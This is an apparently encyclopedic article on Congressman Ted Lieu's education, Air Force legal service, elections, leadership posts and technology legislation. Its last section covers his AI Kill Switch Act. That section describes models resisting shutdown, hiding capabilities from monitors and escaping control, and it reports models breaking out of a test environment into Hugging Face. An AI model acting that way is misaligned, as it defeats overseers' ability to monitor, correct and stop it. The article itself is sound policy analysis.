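# Ted Lieu: education, Air Force service, political career and work on technology policy

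## Education and Air Force service in the biographical and military records

Ted W. Lieu (born 29 March 1969) is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives for California's 36th congressional district, on the western side of Los Angeles County. He has served since January 2015, and in November 2026 House Democrats elected him to chair their caucus from January 2027. Before he held office he was a lawyer, first in the Air Force and then in private practice. He also has a degree in computer science and has used it to build a public identity as "a congressman who codes", though his early career involved a good deal of law and military service and much less computing than that phrase suggests.

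### From Cleveland to Georgetown

Lieu moved from Taipei to Cleveland, Ohio, with his family when he was three. The family at first lived in someone's basement and sold gifts at flea markets, according to *Sen. Ted Lieu's biography*, which his California State Senate office published during the 2013–14 session. His parents later opened a gift shop, where he and his brother helped out, and eventually had six shops. His campaign gives much the same account today. There is no particular reason to doubt this account, but it all comes from Lieu.

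Lieu's education is better documented. According to the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, the official register of past and present members, he graduated from St. Ignatius High School in Cleveland in 1987, earned a BA and a BS from Stanford in 1991, and received his law degree from Georgetown in 1994. SNAC's *Lieu, Ted, 1969-*, an entry in an online catalogue of people who appear in archives, reproduces the directory's text.

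The Directory doesn't say what Lieu studied. The best source for that is *Stanford alum and Congressman-elect Ted Lieu reflects on his Stanford career* (2014), an interview he gave to The Stanford Daily, the university's student newspaper, a few days after he first won a seat in Congress. "Computer science and political science – I got a degree in both", he told the paper. That fits the two degrees listed in the Directory. The BS was in computer science and the BA in political science.

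Asked in an interview about his professors and mentors at Stanford, Lieu said he had liked his political science classes "quite a bit". He singled out Condoleezza Rice, later Secretary of State under George W. Bush, who taught a course he called "The World of Military Politics". He said he disagreed with her on many issues but thought the class was outstanding because it made him think about how the military functions in a democratic society. He also fondly remembered writing a weekly column for the Stanford Daily, and for a while in college he wanted to be an opinion columnist for a living. The student he described was mainly interested in politics and argument. He mentioned no computing course, project or teacher, but the interview was short and about public service, so the omission shouldn't carry much weight.

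The interview as printed gives a wrong date. In a story about his college ambitions, Lieu recalled that The Washington Post published an op-ed of his "in 1999", that it was one of the best days of his life up to then, and that he realised six months later it would never happen again. In 1999 he was eight years out of Stanford and finishing four years in uniform. The correct year is probably 1989, though any year from 1987 to 1991 would fit the story, and either Lieu or the newspaper that printed the interview could have made the mistake.

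His military career also began at Stanford, earlier than most of his biographies suggest. The Stanford Daily later reported, in an article on alumni in public life, that an Air Force ROTC scholarship had brought him to the university and that he had joined Core, a campus group that organised blood drives and tutoring in East Palo Alto. ROTC, the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, trains students to become officers and pays for their studies in return for a commitment to serve. His campaign presents his decision to join as a way of giving back to the country, and he has often said the same. He may well have felt that, though scholarship students normally owe the service anyway.

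The scholarship may also explain a conflict over dates. The Directory dates his entry into the Air Force to 1995, after law school. *Ted Lieu* (2023), a profile from Carnegie Corporation of New York's annual list of notable immigrants, places his entry after college and mentions law school second. Both could be true if he was commissioned when he graduated from Stanford and deferred active duty until he had qualified as a lawyer, as ROTC graduates sometimes do. Neither source gives the date of his commission, so this is a guess.

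Lieu graduated magna cum laude from Georgetown's law school, where he was editor-in-chief of the student-run law journal. Both honours appear in *About Ted*, the biography on the Lieu for Congress campaign site, and in his State Senate office's biography, which adds four American Jurisprudence Awards, prizes for the best work in a law school course. The Directory lists his degree, but the evidence for the honours comes from his own campaign and office. A law school could easily contradict such a claim if it were false.

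He then spent a year as a law clerk at the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states. Clerks research the law and help judges draft opinions. The Directory confirms the court but doesn't name the judge. A separate biographical summary on SNAC names him as Thomas Tang, but its wording closely follows other summaries, so it adds little independent confirmation.

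### An Air Force lawyer on Guam

The Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps is the Air Force's body of uniformed lawyers. The American armed forces have their own criminal code, which covers ordinary crimes such as theft and assault as well as military offences such as desertion and disobeying an order. Some JAG officers prosecute these cases in courts-martial, and others defend the accused.

The rest of a JAG officer's work is advising commanders, who constantly make legal decisions about discipline, contracts, investigations and the use of force, usually without legal training. In the 1990s, commanders also decided whether an accused airman went to trial, and a JAG officer advised them on whether the evidence and the law supported it. Legal advice about missions is called "operations law" and covers what the rules on the use of force permit, what authority the Air Force has over civilians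 in its care, and what agreements bind it on foreign soil.

Lieu was a prosecutor and an adviser to commanders during his active duty from 1995 to 1999, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu promoted to U.S. Air Force colonel*, an article in the Asian American magazine Character Media. The State Senate biography mentions only the prosecuting. Neither source describes a case he tried or an opinion he gave a commander, so they don't show how senior or difficult the work was.

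The most specific claim about these years comes from Lieu for Congress, which says he was chief of operations law for the 36th Air Base Wing at Andersen Air Force Base on Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, when the base took part in Operation Pacific Haven. In 1996 and 1997, the operation evacuated thousands of Kurds from northern Iraq to Guam, out of reach of Saddam Hussein's forces. A wing's operations lawyer would have had plenty to do, because the Air Force had to work out what it could require of thousands of foreign civilians living on a military base. The campaign says Lieu received the Humanitarian Service Medal for his efforts but doesn't describe what he did.

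Character Media also credits him with service in Operation Desert Strike, the American cruise missile attack on Iraq in September 1996. The campaign biography does not mention it. The claim is plausible for someone stationed at Andersen, since B-52 bombers flew from there for the attack, but the magazine does not explain what role he had in it as a lawyer.

The accounts of his medals differ slightly. The State Senate and campaign biographies, published years apart, both list two Meritorious Service Medals, which the services award for outstanding work outside combat, and the Humanitarian Service Medal. Character Media, citing his office, reports "a handful" of Meritorious Service Medals. Two is the better figure because both biographies that give a number have it, but all these accounts originated with Lieu's own staff. The Directory gives only his branch and dates of service, not his medals,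 his posts or even his membership of the JAG Corps, so his campaign is the only source for his role in Pacific Haven.

Lieu's last active-duty posting in these accounts was Los Angeles Air Force Base in El Segundo. According to both biographies, he settled in Southern California because of that posting, and he has lived and run for office there since.

### Law, finance and software

After leaving active duty, Lieu practised civil law at Munger, Tolles & Olson, a Los Angeles firm, and then moved to a financial services company. The State Senate biography gives this order. The Directory lists only "lawyer, private practice" for the period, without an employer or dates, and neither of his own biographies names the financial company or his job there. He also sat on the Rampart Independent Review Panel, part of the response to a corruption scandal in the Los Angeles police.

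None of these accounts includes a paid job writing software. Short biographies leave things out, but the dates also make a long programming job before 1999 unlikely. Lieu left Stanford in 1991 and had a law degree three years later, the usual length of a full-time law course. He then did a clerkship and joined the Air Force, which left time for a summer programming job but not much more. He could conceivably have done technical work at the financial company after that, but nothing published about the job suggests it.

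Lieu's own publicity makes an unrecorded programming career even less likely. Lieu for Congress calls him "a leading voice in artificial intelligence and cybersecurity" and mentions his computer science degree, but no programming job. If he had worked as a programmer, even for a year or two, the campaign would probably have mentioned it. This evidence suggests that he studied computing but has worked in law, finance and politics.

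### How he became a colonel

Lieu joined the Air Force Reserve in 2000 and stayed in the JAG Corps. He was a lieutenant colonel by the time his State Senate biography was written. Public documents record his next promotion, to colonel, the highest rank below general, so the claim can be checked without relying on his office.

The first document, *ARPC announces Reserve Colonel promotions* (Dewey, 2015), is an Air Force announcement dated 7 December 2015. It reports that promotion boards met from 5 to 9 October at the Air Reserve Personnel Center in Colorado and chose 163 of the 1,538 officers they considered. The article gives totals for each professional group but no names, so it does not by itself show that Lieu was among the 163. His congressional office issued a statement on his promotion two days later. The timing is consistent with his selection by these boards but is only weak evidence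 of it.

The names came a week after the announcement. A reserve officer cannot become a colonel until the president has nominated him and the Senate has agreed, and the Congressional Record (2015) for 14 December has the nominations that the Senate received that day. "Ted W. Lieu" is there, for appointment as a colonel in the Reserve of the Air Force, in an entry of his own. Most of the other names are in groups. The groups have no headings to show the officers' professions, but their sizes match the board's totals one after another:

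| Officers | Chosen by the board | Names in the matching Senate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Corps | 14 | 14 |
| Nurse Corps | 13 | 13 |
| Judge advocates | 9 | 9 |
| Medical Service Corps | 5 | 5 |
| Biomedical Sciences Corps | 4 | 4 |
| Dental Corps | 3 | 3 |
| Chaplains | 2 | 2 |
| Non-participating officers, all professions | 4 | 4 entries of one name each |

The general "line" officers are on another list of more than a hundred names. All the rows except the last show the number of "participating" reservists, who train regularly. Non-participating officers keep their reserve status without regular training, which would suit a sitting congressman. The board chose four non-participating officers: a line officer, a chaplain, a doctor and a judge advocate. The Senate's list has four reserve colonels listed on their own, including Lieu, a lawyer.

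These numbers are unlikely to all agree by accident, so the October board was almost certainly his. The match is also some outside evidence that he belonged to the JAG Corps, since the Senate's list makes sense only if one of the four lone names is a judge advocate.

The board chose about one officer in ten, but that rate is a poor guide to Lieu's own chances. Dewey's breakdown lists only one non-participating judge advocate under consideration, and the board selected him. It classes him as "above the promotion zone", which usually means that an earlier board had considered him and passed him over. This was not unusual, since eight of the ten judge advocates chosen that autumn were above the zone.

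The Senate confirmed Lieu's promotion on 28 January 2016, in a long list of military appointments in the Congressional Record (2016), so he could not have held the rank before then. Short biographies, including one of those SNAC reproduces, often date the promotion to 2015, but in December of that year he had only been selected and nominated. Neither entry gives the day the promotion took effect.

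Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James conducted Lieu's promotion ceremony at the Capitol on 15 June 2016, according to *Ted Lieu gets promotion to colonel in US Air Force* (2016), a news report that his office reposted. The guests included Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, and Edward Royce, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. Few reserve lawyers get a ceremony like that, and the guest list reflected his seat in Congress, but the promotion itself had gone through the ordinary steps of board, nomination and Senate vote.

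Lieu retired from the reserve as a colonel in 2021. The older Directory text on SNAC lists his reserve service as "2000-present", while *Ted Lieu*, a page on the legislator-tracking site LegiList, has a newer version that gives the end year. He served four years on active duty and about 21 in the reserve, and he now cites these 25 years of service in debates on military matters. He was also a member of Congress for the last six of those years.

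## Elections and party posts, from Torrance to the House leadership

Lieu began his political career in Torrance, a city in the South Bay of Los Angeles County, while he was an Air Force reservist. He sat on the city's Environmental Quality Commission. On 5 March 2002, voters elected him and two other newcomers to the city council, and he has lost only one election since.

### Two special elections and a defeat

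Lieu entered each house of the California legislature by winning a special election after the sitting member died. Candidates of all parties share one ballot in these elections, and Lieu avoided a runoff both times by getting more than half the votes.

Lieu won the 53rd Assembly district seat, which Mike Gordon had held, in a special election on 13 September 2005 with 25,285 votes, or 59.9%. He was the only Democrat on the ballot. The four Republicans won only 38% combined, so splitting their party's vote didn't decide the result. Turnout was low, as it usually is in special elections. Three times as many people voted in the regular election of 2006, and Lieu won a similar share, 58.5%. In 2008 he won 67.3%.

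Lieu lost the June 2010 Democratic primary for state attorney general, finishing fourth of seven with 237,618 votes, or 10.4%. Kamala Harris won with 33.5%. Alberto Torrico, another assemblyman, and Chris Kelly, a former Facebook privacy executive, also finished ahead of him. It is the only time Lieu has run statewide, and few voters outside his part of Los Angeles County had much reason to know him.

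He left the Assembly that November and was out of office for less than three months. Jenny Oropeza, who represented the 28th State Senate district, had died in October. On 15 February 2011 Lieu won her seat with 56.7% of the vote against seven opponents, one of them a Democrat.

### Foreclosures, conversion therapy and SCA 5

Lieu's best-known law from his Assembly years is the California Foreclosure Prevention Act of 2009, which he wrote during the housing crash. It added 90 days to the foreclosure process unless the lender ran a comprehensive programme for modifying home loans. The law didn't require lenders to modify any particular loan.

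Several of his other Assembly laws were narrower. One lets victims of domestic violence break a lease if they show the landlord a police report or restraining order. Another stops health insurers from rewarding employees for cancelling patients' coverage, and a third gives unpaid leave to the spouses of service members home from deployment.

In the State Senate, Lieu wrote the 2012 law that bans licensed therapists from trying to change the sexual orientation of patients under 18. California was the first state with such a ban, and many others have since copied it. In Congress he has proposed a federal version, the Therapeutic Fraud Prevention Act, but it has not passed.

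Therapists and families challenged the California law in court before it took effect, arguing that it violated their freedom of speech. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court where Lieu had clerked, upheld the law in 2013 as a regulation of treatment, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014. But the Supreme Court criticised that reasoning in a 2018 case about pregnancy clinics, and in 2026 it sided with a Colorado counsellor who had challenged a similar ban as it applied to talk therapy. The 2026 decision concerned Colorado's law, but California's ban also covers talk therapy, so that part of it is now harder to defend.

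In 1996 California voters passed Proposition 209, which bars the state from considering race in public university admissions, among other things. On 30 January 2014, Lieu voted for Senate Constitutional Amendment 5 (SCA 5), which would have asked voters to lift that ban for education. It passed the state Senate with 27 of 40 votes, the minimum for the required two-thirds majority.

Many Asian American families objected strongly because they feared that their children would lose places. On 27 February, Lieu and two other senators who had voted for the amendment, Leland Yee and Carol Liu, asked their colleagues to hold it back while they consulted the "affected communities". The amendment had passed the Senate with no votes to spare, so it could hardly have passed there again without their support. The Assembly never voted on it.

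Lieu had an obvious electoral motive for signing the statement. Henry Waxman, who had represented much of the area in Congress for 40 years, announced his retirement on the day of the SCA 5 vote, and by the end of February Lieu was running for his seat. But Carol Liu signed the same statement and wasn't seeking another office that year, so ambition can't be the whole explanation. At the least, Lieu had misjudged how some of the voters he might have been expected to know best would react to the amendment.

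### The race for Henry Waxman's seat

California holds a "top-two" primary for Congress, in which all the candidates appear on one ballot. The two highest finishers advance to the November election, whatever their party (Santa Monica Daily Press, *Election Results*, 2026). Two Democrats can therefore meet in the general election, and a party with too many candidates can split its vote so that none of them advance.

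Eighteen candidates, ten of them Democrats, were on the June 2014 ballot in the 33rd district. Elan Carr, a Republican prosecutor, came first with 21.6%. Lieu was second with 18.8%, followed by Wendy Greuel, a former Los Angeles city controller, with 16.6%, and the author Marianne Williamson, running without a party, with 13.2%.

Lieu beat Greuel by 2,444 votes in the primary. The ten Democrats together had about 54% of the vote and the three Republicans 31%, so whichever Democrat faced Carr in November was likely to win. Greuel would probably have gone to Congress if about one primary voter in forty had chosen her instead of someone else. Lieu won in November with 59.2%.

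### A safe seat

None of his races since has been close. The district became the 36th in 2023, when new boundaries took effect.

| November election | Votes for Lieu | Share | Republican opponent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 108,331 | 59.2% | Elan Carr | 40.8% |
| 2016 | 219,397 | 66.4% | Kenneth Wright | 33.6% |
| 2018 | 219,091 | 70.0% | Kenneth Wright | 30.0% |
| 2020 | 257,094 | 67.6% | James Bradley | 32.4% |
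| 2022 | 194,299 | 69.8% | Joe Collins | 30.2% |
| 2024 | 246,002 | 68.7% | Melissa Toomim | 31.3% |
| 2026 (count of 6 November) | 182,957 | 72.1% | Houston Brignano | 27.9% |

The 2026 figures come from the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 36* (2026). Every precinct had reported by then, but counties keep counting mailed ballots for weeks, so these figures aren't certified. If his share holds, it will be his best in a general election. Democrats also had a very good year, gaining almost 50 House seats, according to a NewsNation report quoted in Political Wire's *Jeffries to Lead Largest Democratic Caucus in Decades* (2026).

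These margins reflect the district's Democratic lean more than Lieu's own appeal. In 2024 he won 68.7% of the vote there, and Harris won 68% in the presidential race. But the district's voters don't back every Democrat equally. In 2022 the party's candidate for state controller won only 58% there, compared with 67% for Governor Gavin Newsom and nearly 70% for Lieu. Lieu does about as well there as a Democrat can, which suggests that his voters are content with him but doesn't measure his standing in Washington.

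A safe seat frees a member's time and money for other people's campaigns. Lieu had raised about $1.86 million by mid-October 2026 and Brignano about $7,000, according to Daily Bruin's *Incumbent Ted Lieu keeps 36th district House of Representatives seat* (2026). Lieu was one of three national finance co-chairs for the 2026 elections at the DCCC, the committee that raises money to elect House Democrats. Colleagues tend to remember who helped pay for their campaigns, although nobody can say how many votes his fundraising won him in the caucus.

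### Veterans, committees and an impeachment trial

Lieu entered Congress in January 2015 as a member of the minority party, which had little power over legislation, but some of his work on veterans became law. In his first two years he helped secure $35 million to protect Department of Veterans Affairs buildings in West Los Angeles against earthquakes, and helped renew the federal Advisory Committee on Homeless Veterans. He also worked to reauthorise a federal survey of company finances, the Quarterly Financial Report.

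The VA's West Los Angeles campus is a large piece of federal land in a city with thousands of homeless veterans. For years the department had leased parts of it to outsiders, including a private school and a university baseball team. Lieu introduced a House bill to allow leases for veterans' housing, Senator Dianne Feinstein had one in the Senate, and Congress adopted the idea in the West Los Angeles Leasing Act of 2016. The act removed a legal obstacle but couldn't make the department build, and construction was slow. In 2024, after homeless veterans sued, a federal judge ordered the department to provide about 2,500 more homes there, and the government appealed.

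In 2017 he introduced two other bills, neither of which became law. One would have stopped a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, and the other would have ended money bail.

He sits on the Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees and previously served on the Science, Space and Technology Committee. The Judiciary Committee handles impeachments, and after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 he helped to write the article of impeachment against Donald Trump (Daily Bruin, *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair*, 2026). Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, gave him his most visible job in the House when she chose him as one of nine impeachment managers, the members who act as prosecutors in the Senate trial. The vote to convict was 57 to 43, ten votes short of the required two-thirds.

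The role suited Lieu, a former military prosecutor. Pelosi's choice is also better evidence of his standing than re-election in a safe district, because she picked a small team from more than 200 Democrats for a televised trial.

### Up the party ladder

Lieu has held a party post for most of his time in Congress. His fellow first-term Democrats elected him president of their class. In 2017 Pelosi made him an assistant whip, a job that involves finding out how colleagues intend to vote and trying to persuade the doubtful ones. From 2019 to 2023 he co-chaired the Democratic Policy and Communications Committee, which works on the party's message. Debbie Dingell of Michigan and Joe Neguse of Colorado were also co-chairs during those years.

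His hardest leadership race was for vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. Pelosi and her two senior colleagues were stepping back, and most of the posts below them were changing hands. On 30 November 2022 the caucus chose Lieu from four candidates, as Rafu Shimpo's *Rep. Lieu Elected Vice Chair of House Democratic Caucus* (2022) reported. The others were Dingell, Joyce Beatty of Ohio and Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania. Because his colleagues had real alternatives, this vote is better evidence of his support among them than anything that happened in 2026. They re-elected him in November 2024.

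### The caucus chair and the fourth-place dispute

The caucus chair sets the agenda for House Democrats' weekly meetings and presides over them. The chair also creates task forces to develop the party's communications on legislation and policy, according to the Daily Bruin. The post gives Lieu a say in what Democrats discuss and how they present it, but much less control over what the House passes, because the Speaker and the majority leader decide which bills reach the floor.

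The incumbent, Pete Aguilar of California, was moving up to majority whip, and Lieu was the obvious successor. Two months before the vote, Wu (2026) reported in *Inside a low-key House Democratic leadership fight* that allies of both Lieu and Neguse were claiming the fourth-ranking place in a future Democratic majority. Neguse was heading for a different post, assistant speaker, so both men could have the jobs they wanted, but only one could rank fourth.

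The numbering of House Democratic leadership posts changes with control of the House. In the minority, Democrats have a leader and a whip above the caucus chair, so the chair ranks third and the vice chair fourth. *Lieu reelected to key House leadership post* (2024), from Lieu's office, accordingly calls his former post of vice chair "the No. 4 position". NextShark's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become highest-ranking Asian American in House Democratic leadership* ranks it fifth, probably because it also counts the separate post of assistant leader. In the majority, the party gains a Speaker and each post below drops a place. By his office's count, Lieu's promotion from vice chair in the minority to caucus chair in the majority therefore keeps him fourth.

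The election on 18 November 2026 didn't settle whether the caucus chair or the assistant speaker ranks fourth in the House Democratic leadership. Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026) quotes a Politico report that gives Lieu the "No. 4 post". On the same day, *Joe Neguse Elected Assistant Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives* (2026), from Rep. Joe Neguse's office, gave it to Neguse and left Lieu out of its list of the top leadership team. Neguse has a fair precedent, since The Hill described the assistant speakership as the No. 4 post when Katherine Clark took it in 2021, during the last Democratic majority. That put the caucus chair fifth. The ranking affects prestige but not either man's duties.

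Lieu was the only candidate for chair and won by acclamation. The Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus had publicly backed him nine days earlier (CAPAC, 2026). Most of that day's contests had a single candidate, and according to KSL's *Democrats elect historic leadership team as they prepare to take House majority* (2026), Democrats had been outlining the team they wanted for months.

Lieu's uncontested win shows that no colleague thought a challenge was worth making, which is notable because ABC News' *House Democrats prepare to elect leaders for the new Congress* (2026) described the caucus as restive on the eve of the vote. The win doesn't show how many members were enthusiastic about him and how many merely had no one else to vote for, and his election produced no vote count. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader, also ran unopposed for the nomination for Speaker, but he asked for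 a recorded vote, which he won 251 to 11.

Politico wrote that Lieu was positioned to be "the highest-ranking Asian American House member ever", which is correct whether he ranks fourth or fifth. Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, a Japanese American, held higher posts in the Senate. He was its third-ranking Democrat in the 1980s and, from 2010 to 2012, its president pro tempore, an office third in line to the presidency. Daily Bruin is therefore wrong to call Lieu the highest-ranking Asian American "to have ever served in Congress", and KSL makes a similar mistake about congressional leadership as a whole.

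## Technology bills and laws, from Sacramento to the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu has sponsored technology bills since his early years in the California Assembly. The ones that became law deal with bullying, surveillance and computer security. His AI bills are more ambitious and much better known, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### Two California laws

Assembly Bill 86, which Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed in 2008, lets schools suspend or expel pupils for bullying by text message, email or other electronic means. It covers only conduct connected with school and doesn't make such bullying a crime.

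Lieu's other state technology law followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency. He and Joel Anderson, a Republican, introduced Senate Bill 828 in January 2014. Their first version would have stopped state agencies from helping the federal government collect people's electronic data without a specific warrant. Governor Jerry Brown signed a much weaker version that September, which forbids help only when the state has "actual knowledge" that a federal request is illegal or unconstitutional. Officials will rarely know that, so the law probably blocks very little.

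### Encryption and software flaws

In early 2016 legislators in California and New York wanted phone makers to be able to unlock any device sold in their states. Lieu's ENCRYPT Act would have stopped states from requiring this kind of "backdoor". Two Republicans, Blake Farenthold and Mike Bishop, and one Democrat, Suzan DelBene, cosponsored it. Lieu introduced the bill a few days before a federal court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone, but it restricted only states and wouldn't have affected that case. He reintroduced it in 2018 and 2019, but the House never voted on it.

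He had more success with two bills about reporting security flaws. A vulnerability disclosure programme gives outsiders a legal way to report flaws in an organisation's systems, and a bug bounty also pays them for it. The Pentagon ran a bug bounty in 2016, and Lieu wanted other departments to do the same.

Congress created a bug bounty pilot at the Department of Homeland Security in December 2018 as part of the SECURE Technology Act, sponsored by Will Hurd, a Texas Republican. Lieu had introduced the House version of the bounty bill with Scott Taylor, a Virginia Republican, but a version by Senators Maggie Hassan and Rob Portman had already passed the Senate. *Technology and Cybersecurity*, a summary from Lieu's office, says he "authored" a similar bill on the State Department but only that he "championed" the Homeland Security one.

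The State Department bill was more clearly Lieu's. He wrote it with Ted Yoho, a Florida Republican, and the House passed it in 2018 and again in 2019. It became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act, but without the House version's strongest provision, which would have made the department run a bounty pilot. The law instead requires a disclosure programme and a report to Congress on any steps towards a bounty. The department already needed a disclosure programme, because in 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, had ordered civilian agencies to set them up.

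Lieu and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts also proposed a bill to create a voluntary label for internet-connected devices that meet security standards. Congress didn't pass the bill, but the Biden administration later created a similar label. Lieu's office says the bill laid the groundwork for it, which is possible but hard to check.

### Facial recognition, an expert commission and nuclear launch

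Lieu's Facial Recognition Act of 2022 would have required police to get a warrant before using the technology to identify someone, and barred them from using it to record who attends a lawful protest. Under the bill, a match alone could not have justified an arrest. Its other sponsors, including Sheila Jackson Lee and Yvette Clarke, were all Democrats. Neither that bill nor its 2023 successor got out of committee.

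In January 2023 he introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had drafted, and in June he introduced the National AI Commission Act. It would have set up a 20-member commission, with each party choosing half, to recommend how the United States should regulate AI. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, joined him in the House, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii backed the idea in the Senate. A summary from Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2024) also lists a bipartisan bill that would have made government agencies follow federal risk-management guidelines when using AI. Both bills expired without a vote in the full House.

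Lieu, Markey, Buck and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on AI and nuclear weapons in April 2023. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control", meaning that people must control the choice of target and the time, place and manner of use. The Pentagon already had a policy of keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and the bill would have made it law so that a later administration couldn't quietly drop it.

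His 2017 bill against nuclear first use, also with Markey, went much further because it would have limited the president's power to order a strike. The AI bill left that power intact and required only that a person exercise it. This made it easier for a Republican to support, but neither bill passed.

Congress adopted a milder form of the idea in the defence act of December 2024. The act states a US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it does not ban funding. Lieu had argued for such a rule, but so had others in Congress and the Pentagon, so it's hard to say how much he influenced the clause.

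### The AI task force and a deliberately modest bill

Congress never created the expert commission. In February 2024 the House's two party leaders instead set up a task force of 24 House members, 12 from each party, which could only advise. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair and Lieu was co-chair. In its report that December, the task force made 89 recommendations and favoured regulating AI step by step through existing agencies over one sweeping law.

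Lieu put some of that advice into the American Leadership in AI Act in 2026. It would protect whistleblowers who report AI safety risks, act against non-consensual deepfakes, commit the United States to participate in international technical standards bodies, and fund a research prize. Obernolte backed it. Lieu told CNBC that the bill "is not designed to be controversial". CNBC's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026) noted that he had left out the hardest questions: whether federal law should displace state AI laws, and whether AI systems in sensitive uses need testing.

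Even modest bills stalled that year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Lieu's bill had not become law by December.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July 2026 Lieu introduced a much more contentious bill, H.R. 9917, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. A month earlier, Moran had proposed a federal system for reporting AI incidents (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

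The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it operates an AI system trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year, and offers the technology to others. Companies that supply it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

These numbers have precedents in California. SB 1047, a 2024 state bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, used the same $100 million threshold and also required developers to be able to shut down their models. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable and expensively trained systems) has a $500 million revenue threshold and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as Lieu's bill.

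The thresholds might soon change, because the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. At first, the bill would not cover a start-up that had trained a very large model but not yet sold anything.

A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill counts four kinds of event as covered incidents:

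- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A model escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

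Under the bill, the secretary can issue a shutdown order only after determining that an incident has already occurred, so it is not enough for a model to look dangerous. Three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, so a model that concealed something trivial from its monitors could qualify. The sponsors' press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes the power somewhat differently, as one over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

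Before ordering a company to act, the secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require anything from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown, but it would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating data for investigators.

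The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A system could therefore be offline for a week before the request was decided. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A year of fines at the lower maximum would total $730 million, more than the bill's revenue threshold for covering a company.

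### Would it have covered the incidents behind it?

Lieu had already drafted the bill when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The draft on his website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. He introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, and press coverage treated it as a response. The breach drew attention to the bill and probably explains some of the haste.

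That may be one reason the breach fits the definitions awkwardly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and that one of the models was unreleased. The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, concludes that the bill excludes the scenarios that worried lawmakers.

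That is a reasonable reading, though not the only one. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's. The government could argue that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the models got out. OpenAI could answer that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that the episode resulted from such testing. A company facing fines of up to $20 million a day would certainly make that argument, and a court might accept it.

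The unreleased model is a smaller problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill is about systems that companies offer to others, but that condition is in the definition of a covered company. The definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing power, so OpenAI could qualify through its public products and its unreleased model through its training cost. The wording is loose enough that a lawyer could dispute this too.

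Lieu's other example fits even less well. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Such a weakness is not obviously a covered incident, because the model hadn't resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused a disaster. CISA couldn't add it by rule, because it could update the definitions of companies and systems but not of incidents.

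The bill also does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lieu acknowledged this in an interview for CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) and called it "a difficult problem", because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

### Who should be able to order a shutdown?

The most serious objection is about who would use the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* noted that the bill would give it to the Trump administration, which had barred Anthropic from federal work and called the company "radical left" after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Critics feared that the government could use shutdown orders to punish companies it disliked. Charles (2026), *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, raised the complaint from the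 right as well, with a headline that warned of shutdowns "on a whim".

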